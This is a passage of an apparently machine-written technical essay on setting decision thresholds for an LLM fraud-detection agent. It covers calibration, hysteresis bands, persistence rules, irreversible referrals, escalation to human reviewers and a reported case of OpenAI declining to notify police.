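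Suppose the accounts agent writes only 0.80 or 0.90 for matters near the cutoff. For single estimates, margins of 0.016, 0.03 and 0.08 then all exclude every 0.80 and admit every 0.90, as would changing the rule from "0.80 or more" to "more than 0.80". An average of nine estimates reaches 0.827 when at least three of them are 0.90, so requiring that average is equivalent to holding a vote that needs only three of nine.

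Rounding can also hide the noise the company uses to calculate its margin. If the agent writes 0.80 on every run of a pilot, the measured standard deviation is zero, and so is the margin. Yet the unrounded figure could lie anywhere from 0.75 to 0.85, and a slight change in wording might turn every 0.80 into 0.90.

Changing the scale is not a reliable remedy. Dai and Wang recommend a scale from 0 to 20, on which the models' ratings separated right answers from wrong ones somewhat better, but its steps of 0.05 are too coarse for a margin of 0.03. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) reports that smaller scales increased the error on problems with a known correct probability. Asking models to weight several candidate estimates also raised three measures of error by 2 to 4 percentage points.

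A more promising method uses the probabilities that the model computes for each possible number before it writes one. *Leveraging Log Probabilities in Language Models to Forecast Future Events* (2025) averages the candidate numbers, weighted by these probabilities. If a model assigns a probability of 10% to 0.70, 60% to 0.80 and 30% to 0.90, the result is 0.82. With the paper's final settings, repeated forecasts stayed within 1% of each other. The method requires access to token probabilities, which many providers do not offer.

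### When the probabilities are poorly calibrated

A margin allows for random variation around the average result, but not for bias in that average. OIML's guide assumes that the laboratory has already corrected all significant known biases in its instruments. A language model should likewise be *calibrated*, so that about 80% of the matters to which it gives a probability of 0.80 turn out to be fraud.

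Frontier models can be poorly calibrated. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose open mathematical problems that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of solving, and then attempt them. Across the 87 problems in the main analysis, its average stated probability was 0.617, but it solved only 9 (10%). It solved three of the eight problems it rated from 0.80 to 0.89, and failed on the only one it rated at 0.90. The ratings still had some predictive value. About 71% of the time, a problem it solved had a higher rating than one it failed to solve. Predicting success on research problems is unusually hard, and the model had selected problems it was optimistic about, so its fraud estimates could be much better.

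Large errors also occur on easier questions. In Dai and Wang's tests, Gemini 3.1 Pro was right on only 79% of the answers for which it stated a probability of 1.00, so even a margin that required that probability would not have achieved a true rate of 0.80 on those questions. *MSQA* (2026), a set of factual questions from many cultures, found that most models were right 20% to 50% of the time when they stated a confidence above 90%.

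A company also can't assume that a model's confidence is always wrong in the same direction. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions. Five had worse Brier scores than they would have got by guessing at random and reporting 25% confidence. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was badly overconfident on most of the four kinds of question, while Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four. If the model is underconfident, a margin would make the agent miss more frauds than it already does.

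Probabilities that should sum to 100% but don't are an easily checked warning sign. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), models rated four answers, only one of which could be right. The ratings totaled 198% to 315% when the answers appeared as the model's own, and 135% to 243% when they appeared as the user's. The company could ask its agent separately for the probability that the invoices are fraudulent and the probability that they are not, then check whether the two sum to 100%.

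A proper correction requires past matters with known outcomes. If 80% of the matters that the agent rated at 0.90 turned out to be fraud, the company should move its cutoff to a stated 0.90 before adding a margin. A single estimate would then have to reach 0.98, which a model that favours round figures may almost never write. An average of nine estimates would have to reach only 0.927.

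## Hysteresis: separate cutoffs for entering and leaving a state

A margin moves the line that an estimate has to reach, and the flips move with it. Hysteresis uses two lines. The system enters a state, such as an open inquiry into a supplier, when an estimate reaches a higher cutoff, and leaves it only when an estimate falls below a lower one. With cutoffs of 0.85 and 0.75, the accounts agent would follow this rule:

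- If no inquiry is open and the estimate is 0.85 or more, open one.
- If an inquiry is open and the estimate is below 0.75, close it.
- Otherwise, change nothing.

The gap between the cutoffs is the *hysteresis band*. Inside it, the decision depends on the current state, so the agent has to store whether an inquiry is open.

The standard example is the Schmitt trigger, an electronic switch that Otto Schmitt described in 1938. In the University of Plymouth's *Hysteresis and the Schmitt Trigger*, the output changes from green to red when the input voltage rises above 1.98 V, and changes back only when it falls below 1.32 V. Once the output is red, noise that briefly pulls the voltage down to 1.9 V doesn't change it.

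Hysteresis helps only when a system judges the same case repeatedly. When the agent first checks a supplier, no inquiry is open, so only the 0.85 cutoff matters and the rule works like a margin of 0.05. The lower cutoff comes into use if the agent checks the supplier again after each new invoice.

### How often noise switches the state

Suppose that a case's centre stays the same and the noise is independent from one check to the next. Let p be the chance that an estimate reaches the upper cutoff, and q the chance that it falls below the lower one. If the inquiry is open for a share s of the time, it opens on (1 − s)p of checks and closes on sq of them. In the long run these must be equal, so s = p/(p + q). Adding the openings and closings gives

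switches per check = 2pq/(p + q)

With a single cutoff, q is 1 − p, and the formula becomes 2p(1 − p), the flip rate. The table gives the switches per check for the accounts agent:

| Centre of the case | One cutoff, 0.80 | Band 0.75–0.85 | Band 0.70–0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.16 | 0.02 |
| 0.82 | 0.45 | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| 0.85 | 0.27 | 0.04 | 0.003 |
| 0.90 | 0.04 | 0.003 | under 0.001 |

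For a case centred at 0.80, the inquiry opens or closes on every second check with a single cutoff, every sixth with the narrower band and every 44th with the wider one.

Hysteresis also helps a lot when evidence accumulates. Suppose the centre rises by 0.01 with each invoice, from 0.65 to 0.95. Ideally, the inquiry would open once and stay open. With one cutoff, it opens or closes 5.7 times on average. With a band of 0.75–0.85, the average is 1.6, and the inquiry is more likely to be open than closed by the time the centre reaches 0.82.

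*Eureka* (2026), which describes a system that reorganises its own AI agents during scientific work, proves a stronger result for noise with a fixed maximum. If the band is wider than twice the largest possible error, noise alone cannot reverse a switch. Suppose estimates never stray more than 0.06 from their centre and the band runs from 0.72 to 0.88. Noise can cover at most 0.12 of the band's 0.16 width, so the centre must move by at least 0.04 before the state can change back. Bell-curve noise has no maximum, so for the accounts agent a wide band makes such reversals rare but not impossible.

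These figures describe one agent over time and don't mean that two separate runs will agree. If two copies of the agent each follow a supplier centred at 0.80, each has an inquiry open half the time, so after many checks they disagree 50% of the time, whatever the width of the band. For a centre of 0.82, long-run disagreement falls from 45% with one cutoff to 35% with the narrower band and 23% with the wider one. Disagreement falls much less than switching because hysteresis keeps each copy in its state for longer, including when the two copies are in different states.

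### Deadbands in industrial alarms

Plant engineers call the hysteresis band a deadband, and they usually put it on one side of the alarm limit without moving the limit itself. In *OperAItor* (2026), a framework in which LLM agents operate a chemical process, a high alarm with limit L and hysteresis h comes on when the measurement reaches L and clears only when the measurement falls below L − h. The alarm informs the agents but does not determine the corrective action.

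Lowering the exit cutoff without changing the entry cutoff can increase errors. Naghoosi (2011), in *Alarm Limits, Deadbands and Chattering*, a master's thesis at the University of Alberta, worked out when this happens. The false-alarm rate is the share of normal operation during which the alarm is on, p/(p + q). The missed-alarm rate is the share of abnormal operation during which the alarm is off, q/(p + q), with p and q recalculated for abnormal data. Lowering the exit cutoff makes q smaller, so it always increases false alarms and reduces missed alarms.

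In one of the thesis's simulations, a measurement averages 2 in normal operation and 5 in abnormal operation, with a standard deviation of 1 in both. Naghoosi's formulas give these rates, with the deadband as a percentage of the alarm limit and the false-alarm rate first in each pair:

| Alarm limit | No deadband | 20% deadband | 40% deadband |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 15.9% and 2.3% | 19.5% and 0.5% | 27.4% and 0.1% |
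| 3.5 | 6.7% and 6.7% | 7.8% and 1.5% | 11.0% and 0.2% |
| 4.0 | 2.3% and 15.9% | 2.5% and 4.1% | 3.4% and 0.6% |

Naghoosi combined the two rates into a single measure of error, the square root of the sum of their squares. With the limit at 3.0, any deadband increased the error. At 3.5, the error fell as the deadband widened to about 10%, then rose. At 4.0, where missed alarms were the main problem, a deadband reduced the error considerably.

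The thesis also found that a wider deadband can increase chattering, the rapid repetition of an alarm. Naghoosi measured chattering with an index that gives more weight to alarms close together and then divides by the number of alarms. Two alarms one second apart get the maximum score of 1, and a third alarm two seconds later lowers the score to 0.75. The finding is consistent with the switching formula, in which a smaller q always means fewer switches, because a deadband can reduce the number of alarms and still raise the index if the remaining alarms are closer together.

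The accounts agent may wrongly keep suppliers under inquiry more often if it still opens inquiries at 0.80 but closes them only at 0.70. A supplier whose scores centre on 0.78 should not be under inquiry, but it is 34% of the time with a single cutoff at 0.80, and 86% of the time with the added cutoff at 0.70. With cutoffs spaced evenly around 0.80, at 0.85 for opening and 0.75 for closing, the figure falls to 23%.

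Naghoosi's simulations support moving the entry cutoff when adding a separate exit cutoff. The best alarm limit was 3.5 without a deadband and about 4 with a deadband of 25%. On data from a real flow meter with a low-flow alarm, moving the limit from 12 to 16.5 while keeping the deadband at 23% cut alarms from 75 to 47. Industry standards recommend fixed deadbands, such as 5% for flow and 1% for temperature, but Naghoosi argues that each deadband should be based on the measurement's history, because noise differs between measurements.

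### Delay timers and persistence rules

A system can also ignore brief excursions by waiting before it changes state. The OPC Foundation's *Example for On-Delay, Off Delay and ReAlarmTime*, part of a set of industrial standards, describes a motor that draws a large current for a moment when it starts. An on-delay prevents this from causing an alarm by requiring the current to stay above the limit for a set time. An off-delay keeps the alarm on through a brief dip below the limit.

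Hospitals also delay alarms. According to *Classification of Methods to Reduce Clinical Alarm Signals for Remote Patient Monitoring* (2023), a delay of 14 seconds halved false alarms in an intensive care unit, and a delay of 19 seconds cut alarms by 67%. In a record of 316,688 alarms from trauma patients, a 5-second delay would have removed 49%.

A persistence rule requires a condition to hold for a set number of consecutive checks instead of a set number of seconds. *Fire Now, Fire Later* (2019) applies one to models that predict whether a business process will go wrong. The alarm fires only if the predicted probability stays above the threshold for a set number of consecutive events. The number of events and the threshold must be tuned together, since each affects how easily the alarm fires.

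If each independent check reaches the cutoff with probability p, the average number of checks until n in a row have reached it is

(1 − pⁿ)/((1 − p)pⁿ)

The table compares acting on one estimate of 0.80 or more with waiting for three in a row:

| Centre of the case | Average checks until one estimate reaches 0.80 | Average checks until three in a row do |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 44 | about 87,000 |
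| 0.75 | 6.3 | 296 |
| 0.78 | 2.9 | 36 |
| 0.82 | 1.5 | 7.4 |
| 0.90 | 1.02 | 3.1 |

The rule almost eliminates action on cases well below the cutoff, but a clear case waits about two extra checks. If the agent checks each supplier weekly, that means two more weeks of payments to a probable fraudster. A case just above the cutoff waits about six extra weeks. Hysteresis also delays action. With a band of 0.70–0.90, a case centred at 0.82 waits 18 checks on average before an inquiry opens.

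### Acts that cannot be undone

The accounts agent can close an internal inquiry, but the company cannot make the police or a regulator forget a report. When an act is irreversible, there is no exit cutoff, and each further check is another chance for noise to trigger it. If the chance is 5% per check and the checks are independent, the chance over twenty checks is

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%

This undermines the margin of 0.082, which was meant to limit the referral of a matter centred at 0.80 to 5% of runs. If the agent checks the matter after each of twenty invoices, it will probably refer it at some point. Without a margin, even a matter centred at 0.70 has a 37% chance of reaching 0.80 at least once in twenty checks, although the chance on any one check is only 2.3%.

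The same problem affects automated monitors that run many tests at once. *Output-Only Identification and Spectral Monitoring of Coupled Feedback Networks* (2026) tested an alarm that watches 20 connections over 151 overlapping time windows. Although each test had a strict threshold, the alarm went off in 90% of simulated runs in which nothing had changed. Raising the threshold and requiring more consecutive detections reduced this to 10%, but the alarm then missed 18 of 40 real changes, compared with none under the loosest rule.

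A company can keep the total chance down mainly by limiting the number of checks or by setting the margin for all of them together. To keep the chance at 5% over twenty checks, each check can have a chance of only 0.26%, which requires a margin of 0.14 and a line at 0.94. This higher line misses fewer real frauds than it might seem to, because their chances of reaching it also accumulate. A matter centred at 0.90 has a 21% chance of reaching 0.94 on each check, but a 99% chance of reaching it at least once in twenty.

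Alternatively, the company can require several estimates in a row to reach the line. With the line at 0.882, a matter centred at 0.80 has about a 0.2% chance of reaching it three times in a row within twenty checks. A matter centred at 0.90 takes about eight checks on average to do so. Requiring a run of estimates without a margin is not enough for a case at the cutoff itself, because if each estimate has an even chance of reaching 0.80, the chance of three in a row within twenty checks is 79%.

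These figures assume independent noise, but repeated checks usually use the same wording. With the earlier split between wording and sampling variance, the chance that at least one estimate reaches 0.882 falls from 64% to about 41% when all twenty checks use one wording. But the chance of three in a row rises from 0.2% to about 2%, because a wording that produces one high estimate tends to produce others. Using a different wording for each check would make the persistence rule more reliable.

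The accounts agent could use hysteresis for internal inquiries, which are reversible, opening one at 0.85 and closing it at 0.75. For outside reports, which are irreversible, it could use a persistence rule and recommend one only after three consecutive estimates of 0.882 or more, each from a different wording. It should make a new estimate only when new evidence arrives, because rechecking unchanged files mostly adds chances for error.

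Some safeguards for AI systems are irreversible by design. *HRGuard* (2026) describes a gate that scores conversations for signs that someone is using an AI model to manipulate another person. The gate turns on when either the risk score for one turn or a running total crosses a threshold, and it stays on for the rest of the conversation. This prevents a manipulator from waiting for the score to fall and trying again. But a single mistaken score also blocks the rest of the conversation, and the chance of such a mistake grows with every turn. A permanent gate is easier to justify for stopping a conversation than for reporting someone to the police, because wrongly stopping a conversation does much less harm than a false report.

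### Hysteresis in AI systems

Several recent designs for AI agents include hysteresis, but most describe the rule without measuring its effect. *ADE-PRF* (Liu, 2026), a framework for monitoring groups of agents, combines 20 signals into a health score from 0 to 100. The system moves from "Safe" to "Watch" at 85 or below and returns at 88. It moves from "Watch" to "Alert" below 70 and returns at 73. Below 50, it begins a controlled shutdown that only a person can reverse. Liu says the three-point gaps prevent noise from causing rapid changes of state. The main results, from 15 days of operation, cover how well the framework forecasts the score, so they don't show whether a three-point gap works better than a gap of one or six points.

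Other designs vary the rule according to the stakes. *Toward Standardized Cross-Vendor Agent Tool Trust Management in Autonomous Networks* (2026) adds a timer and cancels a tool's downgrade if the tool's trust score recovers before the time is up. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) lets an agent reverse its last decision only if this improves its objective by a set amount. It relies on hysteresis alone for acts of low or moderate importance, and also requires other agents to agree to highly important acts. The paper uses control theory to size the band, but acknowledges that the theory's assumptions have not been shown to hold for an AI agent.

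In *Bistable by Construction*, Modgil (2026) compared two triggers on 20 recorded runs of a coding agent. A monitor gave the agent a "frustration" score that rose with signs of trouble and decayed over time. One trigger fired on every action for which the score was at least 0.7. When actions followed each other within a second, it fired a median of 18 times per run. The other trigger fired when the score crossed 0.7 from below, and could not fire again until the score had dropped below 0.5. It fired between zero and three times per run in every condition. In a live run of 32 actions, the score was at least 0.7 for 25 actions, but the second trigger fired only once.

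Most of this difference probably comes from other features of the triggers, not the gap between 0.5 and 0.7. The first trigger reports every moment the score spends above the line, whereas the second reports only a crossing. When Modgil replayed the runs with realistic timing, the score crossed 0.7 only once in 19 of 20 runs, so a trigger that reported crossings would have fired rarely even without a gap. The second trigger also had to wait five actions between firings. None of the triggers reliably matched the moments when human annotators would have intervened, so fewer alarms did not mean better-timed ones. The annotators agreed with one another only slightly more than chance would predict.

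The most direct test of band width comes from Hu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *HALMES*. Their method reduces hallucinations, meaning false details, in a model's descriptions of images. A small detector reads the model's internal activity as it writes and estimates the risk of a hallucination. If the risk stays above an upper threshold for several tokens, the system switches on a correction, and it switches the correction off once the risk has stayed below a lower threshold for several tokens. The researchers varied the gap between the thresholds and measured the share of descriptions with a hallucination:

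| Gap between the thresholds | Descriptions with a hallucination |
|---|---|
| None | 41% |
| 0.05 | 45% |
| 0.10 | 31% |
| 0.15 | 46% |

A gap of 0.10 did best, but the other two gaps did worse than no gap. A useful band seems unlikely to become harmful when made slightly narrower or wider, which suggests that chance explains part of the pattern. The test used one model and one correction method on a small set of images. All the rates are whole percentages, which would fit a sample of 100 images, and in a sample that size a difference between 41% and 31% could easily be luck. Hu and colleagues also chose new thresholds for each gap to limit false alarms, so the gap was not the only thing that changed. They measured hallucinations but not the number of switches, so the test cannot show whether the band made the correction steadier.

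None of these studies tests hysteresis on an LLM's repeated probability estimates for the same case. The argument for using it in the accounts agent relies on the switching formula and on long experience with alarms and circuits, where noise is easier to measure.

### Different treatment for the same evidence

Hysteresis can treat two identical cases differently. Suppose two suppliers have equivalent files, and the agent's estimates for both are centred at 0.80. In March, noise pushes the first supplier's estimate to 0.86, and the agent opens an inquiry. The second supplier's estimate has never passed 0.84. In April both get 0.80, but only the first is still under investigation. The company would have trouble explaining this to the first supplier, because the evidence on both is equivalent.

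A single cutoff at 0.80 would also give two cases with scores centred there different results half the time, so it would treat them no more equally at any given moment. But their results would change often, and an inquiry would last two checks on average. The average is about six checks with a band of 0.75–0.85 and about 44 with a band of 0.70–0.90. If the checks are weekly, the wider band therefore turns one unlucky score into months of investigation.

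Whether this is acceptable depends on how disruptive a change of state is. Opening an inquiry may mean freezing payments and requesting documents, so an inquiry that opens and closes every fortnight may be worse for the supplier than one that runs for six weeks. If the state is only a label on a dashboard, there is little to justify the unequal treatment. *Eureka* describes the harm of staying in an outdated state. If each period in the wrong state does at least a certain amount of harm, the total grows at least in proportion to the delay, so the band should not be wider than the noise requires.

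Even if the earlier estimate of 0.86 is evidence, averaging uses it better than hysteresis does, because hysteresis, like a vote, ignores how far the estimate was from the cutoff. Averaging also allows a narrower band, so fewer suppliers fall in the range where their previous status determines the result. If each check uses the mean of nine independent estimates, a band of about 0.77–0.83 gives the same switching rate at the cutoff as 0.70–0.90 does for single estimates.

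The company can also limit how long a supplier stays under investigation because of a chance result. The OPC Foundation describes a re-alarm time for industrial alarms, after which an alarm that is still active returns to its unacknowledged state, as if it had just occurred. An inquiry could similarly expire after, say, eight weeks unless a fresh set of estimates reaches the entry cutoff. A supplier whose estimates centre on 0.80 would then usually be released, while one whose estimates centre on 0.90 would usually remain under investigation.

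## Sending near-cutoff cases to humans

All the methods so far leave every decision to the agent. The company could instead have the agent hand close cases to a person, which is *escalation*. "Refer" already means sending a matter for investigation, so the accounts agent now has three options:

- If the estimate is 0.85 or more, refer the matter.
- If the estimate is below 0.75, keep paying.
- Otherwise, escalate the matter, so that a person decides whether to refer it.

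In the case centred at 0.82, a single run refers the matter 27% of the time, keeps paying 8% of the time and escalates the rest of the time. The chance that one of two runs refers the matter and the other keeps paying is 2 × 0.274 × 0.081, or 4%, compared with 45% under a single cutoff. But runs can also differ on whether to escalate, so the chance that two runs differ at all is 1 − (0.274² + 0.081² + 0.645²), or 50%. If the agent first averages nine independent estimates, this falls to 7%.

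| Centre of the case | Flip rate with one cutoff | One run refers, the other keeps paying | Any difference, single estimates | Any difference, averages of nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 50% | 5% | 48% | 0.5% |
| 0.82 | 45% | 4% | 50% | 7% |
| 0.85 | 27% | 2% | 52% | 50% |
| 0.90 | 4% | 0.2% | 27% | 0.3% |

As with a margin, some of the instability moves to the new cutoffs, which separate automatic decisions from human review. A case whose estimates centre on 0.85 goes to a person about half the time, however many estimates the agent averages. This does less harm than an ordinary flip, because the person may also decide to refer the matter.

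In the caseload described earlier, the share of matters that one run would refer and another would pass falls from 1.2% to about 0.1%. This requires 220 reviews for every 10,000 matters, about as many as the agent used to refer. With averages of nine, a zone of 0.783–0.817 gives the same protection at the cutoff and requires about 70 reviews.

### Chow's reject rule and the cost of review

The three-way rule comes from work on machines that read printed characters. Chow (1957) assigned weights to errors, rejections and correct readings to derive the best recognition system. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) explains that the optimal machine rejects an item when the probability of its most likely label is too low. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the rule for two labels. If the penalty is 1 for an error and c for a rejection, the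 machine answers yes when the probability of yes is above 1 − c, answers no when it is below c, and rejects everything in between. With c at 0.2, it rejects items whose probability of yes is between 0.2 and 0.8.

The accounts agent needs a more general version, because its two errors have different costs and its reviewers make mistakes. As before, p is the probability of fraud, W the harm of a wrong referral and M the harm of a missed fraud, so referring a matter automatically costs (1 − p) × W on average and passing it over costs p × M. Let r be the cost of the reviewer's time and h the expected cost of the reviewer's errors. Review pays when

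the smaller of (1 − p) × W and p × M is greater than r + h

If reviewers wrongly refer a share a of the honest suppliers they see and miss a share b of the frauds, then

h = (1 − p) × a × W + p × b × M

Suppose a wrong referral costs $40,000, a missed fraud $10,000 and a review $500, and that reviewers wrongly refer 10% of honest suppliers and miss 30% of frauds. If the probability of fraud is 0.80, either automatic decision costs $8,000 on average. Review costs $500 plus an average of $3,200 for the reviewers' errors, so it saves $4,300. Review saves money when the probability is between 0.41 and 0.91, so this range is the review zone.

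That is much wider than the zone needed to prevent flips, and it would send about a third of all matters to reviewers. If the company has too few reviewers for this, it should start with the matters closest to 0.80, where the saving is greatest, and then extend the zone further below the cutoff than above it. Each step of 0.01 reduces the saving by $110 below the cutoff but by $390 above it, because the expected harm of a wrong referral falls quickly as fraud becomes more likely.

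These calculations treat the agent's estimate as the true probability. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule does not give the best tradeoff when the probabilities contain errors, and proposes separate thresholds for different classes. The company should therefore check the agent's calibration before calculating a zone from costs.

### A guaranteed rate of agreement with humans

A company may also want some assurance about the decisions it leaves to the machine. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, provided one for LLM judges that choose the better of two answers. The user sets a target, such as 90% agreement with the majority of human annotators, and the method finds a confidence threshold that meets it:

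1. Collect cases that people have already judged. The main experiment used 500.
2. Record the LLM's verdict and confidence on each case.
3. Start with a very high threshold. Among the cases that clear it, count the disagreements with the human verdicts and calculate an upper bound on the true rate of disagreement.
4. Lower the threshold step by step, and keep the last one before the bound exceeds 10%.

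The upper bound allows for luck in the sample. If the user accepts a 10% risk that the sample is misleading, five disagreements among 100 cases give a bound of about 9%, which passes, but six give a bound just above 10%, which fails.

To measure confidence, Jung and colleagues prompted the judge five times, each time with examples of a different annotator's preferences, and averaged the resulting probabilities. This roughly halved GPT-4's calibration error compared with asking it for a confidence figure. They also arranged three models in a cascade. The cheapest model judges first, a stronger one takes over whenever confidence is too low, and the system abstains if no model's confidence is high enough.

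With a target of 90% agreement on summaries, the cascade judged 55.7% of cases and met the target in 90.8% of 1,000 random splits of the data. Accepting GPT-4's verdicts whenever its confidence was at least 90% covered 89.6% of cases but met the target in only 42% of splits.

The guarantee holds only if future cases come from the same source as the calibration cases, so it no longer holds if fraudsters change their methods. It also covers only the average over all accepted verdicts, so agreement could be much lower for one type of supplier. The agreement is with people, who may be wrong about fraud. Even with the guarantee, the same case may be treated differently a second time, because a confidence score can vary around its threshold just as an estimate can.

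*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) is one of two 2026 papers that extend the method. When the judge is unsure, it searches the web for evidence and tries again, with a second threshold for the new verdict. It abstains only if it is still unsure. The accounts agent could similarly request a delivery note before sending the case to a reviewer. The paper's proof covers a pair of thresholds fixed in advance, but the method searches many pairs for the one that accepts the most cases. The paper therefore also reports a more cautious version that corrects for the search. It doesn't test human review.

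In *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that the assumption that disagreement falls as confidence rises breaks down when a judge must choose among many answers. They used a score where 0 means that confidence and agreement rise together perfectly and 0.5 means that they are unrelated. Qwen2.5-72B's score rose from 0.14 with five candidate summaries to 0.34 with twenty. Their method first draws up a shortlist that probably contains the best answer, then either picks one or abstains. If each stage is 95% reliable, the guarantee for the whole is 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%. An agent that picks the most suspicious of twenty suppliers might need this method, but one that only decides whether to refer a single supplier doesn't.

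### Predicting which verdicts are wrong

Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Performance Predictors*, studied escalation in content moderation. They had LLMs decide whether texts and videos broke rules on subjects such as hate, violence and drugs. The LLM could answer yes or no, or say that the evidence or the policy was inconclusive. A small statistical model then used three kinds of signal to predict whether the verdict was correct:

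- the probabilities the LLM computed for the possible answers, including the gap between the top two;
- the confidence the LLM stated;
- whether the LLM had called the evidence or the policy inconclusive.

The last signal can also determine where a case goes. The researchers suggest sending cases with poor evidence to senior reviewers and using cases with unclear policy to improve the guidelines. For the accounts agent, a missing invoice would be poor evidence, and a rule that doesn't say whether splitting an invoice counts as fraud would be unclear policy.

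The system escalates a verdict when its predicted chance of being correct is too low. Bachar and colleagues chose that threshold by minimising

cost = E × (errors trusted) + (R − E) × (errors escalated) + R × (correct verdicts escalated)

where E is the cost of an error and R the cost of a review, which they set at about 0.64 × E. On the text dataset, with GPT-4o-mini as the moderator, their method reduced this cost to $38, from $132 for the best single signal. It escalated 148 verdicts instead of 331. Results on the videos were mixed, with large savings for some models and none for others.

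The dollar figures overstate the saving because the formula counts each caught error twice. The first term already excludes caught errors, and the second subtracts their cost again. The 150 errors in the test set would cost $127 without review, or about $0.85 each, and a review costs about $0.54. The 148 reviews alone would cost $80, more than twice the reported total.

The reported figures imply that the method caught about 100 of the 150 errors. The reviews and the remaining errors together would cost about $123, only $4 less than trusting every verdict. By the same calculation, using the method with the other six models on this dataset would cost about as much as no review, or more. The formula also assumes that reviewers never make mistakes. However, the method needed less than half as many reviews as the best single signal, which caught about 103 errors.

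Bachar and colleagues also tried having the LLMs reason step by step (chain of thought) before giving a verdict. This inflated the models' confidence and made it less calibrated, so the researchers left those runs out of their reported results. If reasoning has the same effect on fraud estimates, it could push doubtful cases out of the review zone. A company that lets its agent reason should set the zone using estimates made with reasoning, and check how many past errors fall outside the zone.

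### How people decide when the AI abstains

Calculations of this kind usually assume that reviewers decide an escalated case as they would have without any AI. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption with 259 clinicians. Each read nine descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure and decided which possible causes to treat (pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or a combination of them).

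They judged the first three patients without AI. For the other six, one group saw the AI's score for every condition. The other group saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of the scores that the researchers knew to be wrong, and of a few correct ones. The table covers the conditions on which the AI was wrong or would have deferred:

| | No AI | AI scores shown | AI defers |
|---|---|---|---|
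| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding the wrong scores removed the extra unneeded treatments, but clinicians missed as many needed treatments as when they saw the wrong scores. Overall accuracy was 62% with no AI and 55% with deferral, a difference that could be due to chance, but the rise in missed treatments was statistically significant. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have taken a withheld score as a sign that the condition was absent, although all of them had confirmed that it did not mean this. The AI's scores for the other conditions may also have distracted them. Missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had not used AI in their practice and by 2 points among those who had, though the study was too small to test this difference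 properly.

The clinicians always saw the patients without AI first, so the order may explain part of the change. The accounts agent also checks only for fraud, so a reviewer would have no other scores to distract them. Even so, an effect of this size would change the review zone that the cost rule gives. In the example above, the zone would be 0.72–0.87 if the company's reviewers made errors at the rates the clinicians did without AI. It would shrink to 0.76–0.83 at the clinicians' error rates when the AI deferred, because review is worth less when reviewers miss more frauds.

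The mix of cases that reach reviewers can also affect their accuracy. *Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026) found that common deferral methods send people a disproportionate share of rare cases. In a set of chest X-rays, the rarer class made up 3.2% of the training images. When the methods deferred 10% of all images, they deferred 38% to 48% of the rarer class.

The researchers then had 226 people sort 150 images of galaxies into smooth and non-smooth. Participants classified 72% of smooth galaxies correctly when half the images were smooth, but only 62% when 90% were. Accuracy on non-smooth galaxies also fell when they were in the majority. This is probably because people who expect a mixture start to doubt themselves after a long run of identical answers. The participants were not experts and got no feedback, so experienced fraud investigators may be less affected.

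The accounts agent would send reviewers the cases where it estimates the probability of fraud at between 0.75 and 0.85. If its estimates are well calibrated, nearly 80% of those cases are fraud. A reviewer who expects about half to be honest might clear some guilty suppliers to match that expectation. Pesenti and colleagues suggest telling reviewers that the cases may be unevenly distributed.

But telling reviewers the agent's estimate for each case is riskier. Pesenti and colleagues cite an experiment by Bondi and colleagues in which people who saw the model's prediction stayed too close to it, an effect called anchoring. Anchoring would also bring the agent's noise back into the decision. A reviewer who refers every matter marked 0.80 or more and clears the rest restores the original rule, with its flip rate of 45% for the case centred at 0.82. The company can avoid this by having reviewers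 record their own decision before they see the estimate.

### Reviewers who disagree with each other

Independent reviewers also add noise, because close cases are often hard for people too, and reviewers may weigh the same invoices differently. In the Prompt Lottery study, human annotators agreed more than the models did, but their agreement was far from perfect.

Suppose that reviewers would refer the matter centred at 0.82 some share of the time, and that a different reviewer handles it on each run. The flip rate for the final outcome combines the agent's noise with the reviewers':

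| Chance that a reviewer refers the matter | Final flip rate, single estimates | Final flip rate, averages of nine |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 48% | 50% |
| 70% | 40% | 41% |
| 90% | 25% | 17% |
| 100% | 15% | under 0.1% |

If only 70% of reviewers would refer the matter, the final outcome flips about 40% of the time, slightly less than the 45% for the agent alone. Averaging doesn't help, because it sends nearly every run to a reviewer. Human review therefore makes the outcome of a close case more consistent only if reviewers agree with one another more than the agent's runs do. Written criteria, a record of earlier decisions and a voting panel can all help, though a panel multiplies the workload.

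Workload can also reduce the quality of each review. The clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' study had about 20 minutes for nine patients. A reviewer with a long queue might give each supplier less attention and rely more on the agent's summary. That summary can carry over the agent's noise, so giving reviewers the original files is safer.

### OpenAI's decisions on telling the police

OpenAI's decisions about violent ChatGPT users are a high-stakes example of human review of close cases. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), automated systems flag worrying conversations, and trained staff then read them in context. Staff can dismiss a case, ban the user or refer the case for a deeper investigation with structured criteria. The company notifies the police when it sees an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

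In June 2025, OpenAI's automated systems flagged an account in which a user had described gun violence over several days. Financial Express' *The chatbot killer*, which relays Wall Street Journal reporting, says about a dozen employees examined the messages. Some wanted to tell the Canadian authorities, and others doubted the case met the standard for doing so. OpenAI's leaders decided it did not, and the company banned the account. In February 2026, the user, Jesse Van Rootselaar, allegedly killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia.

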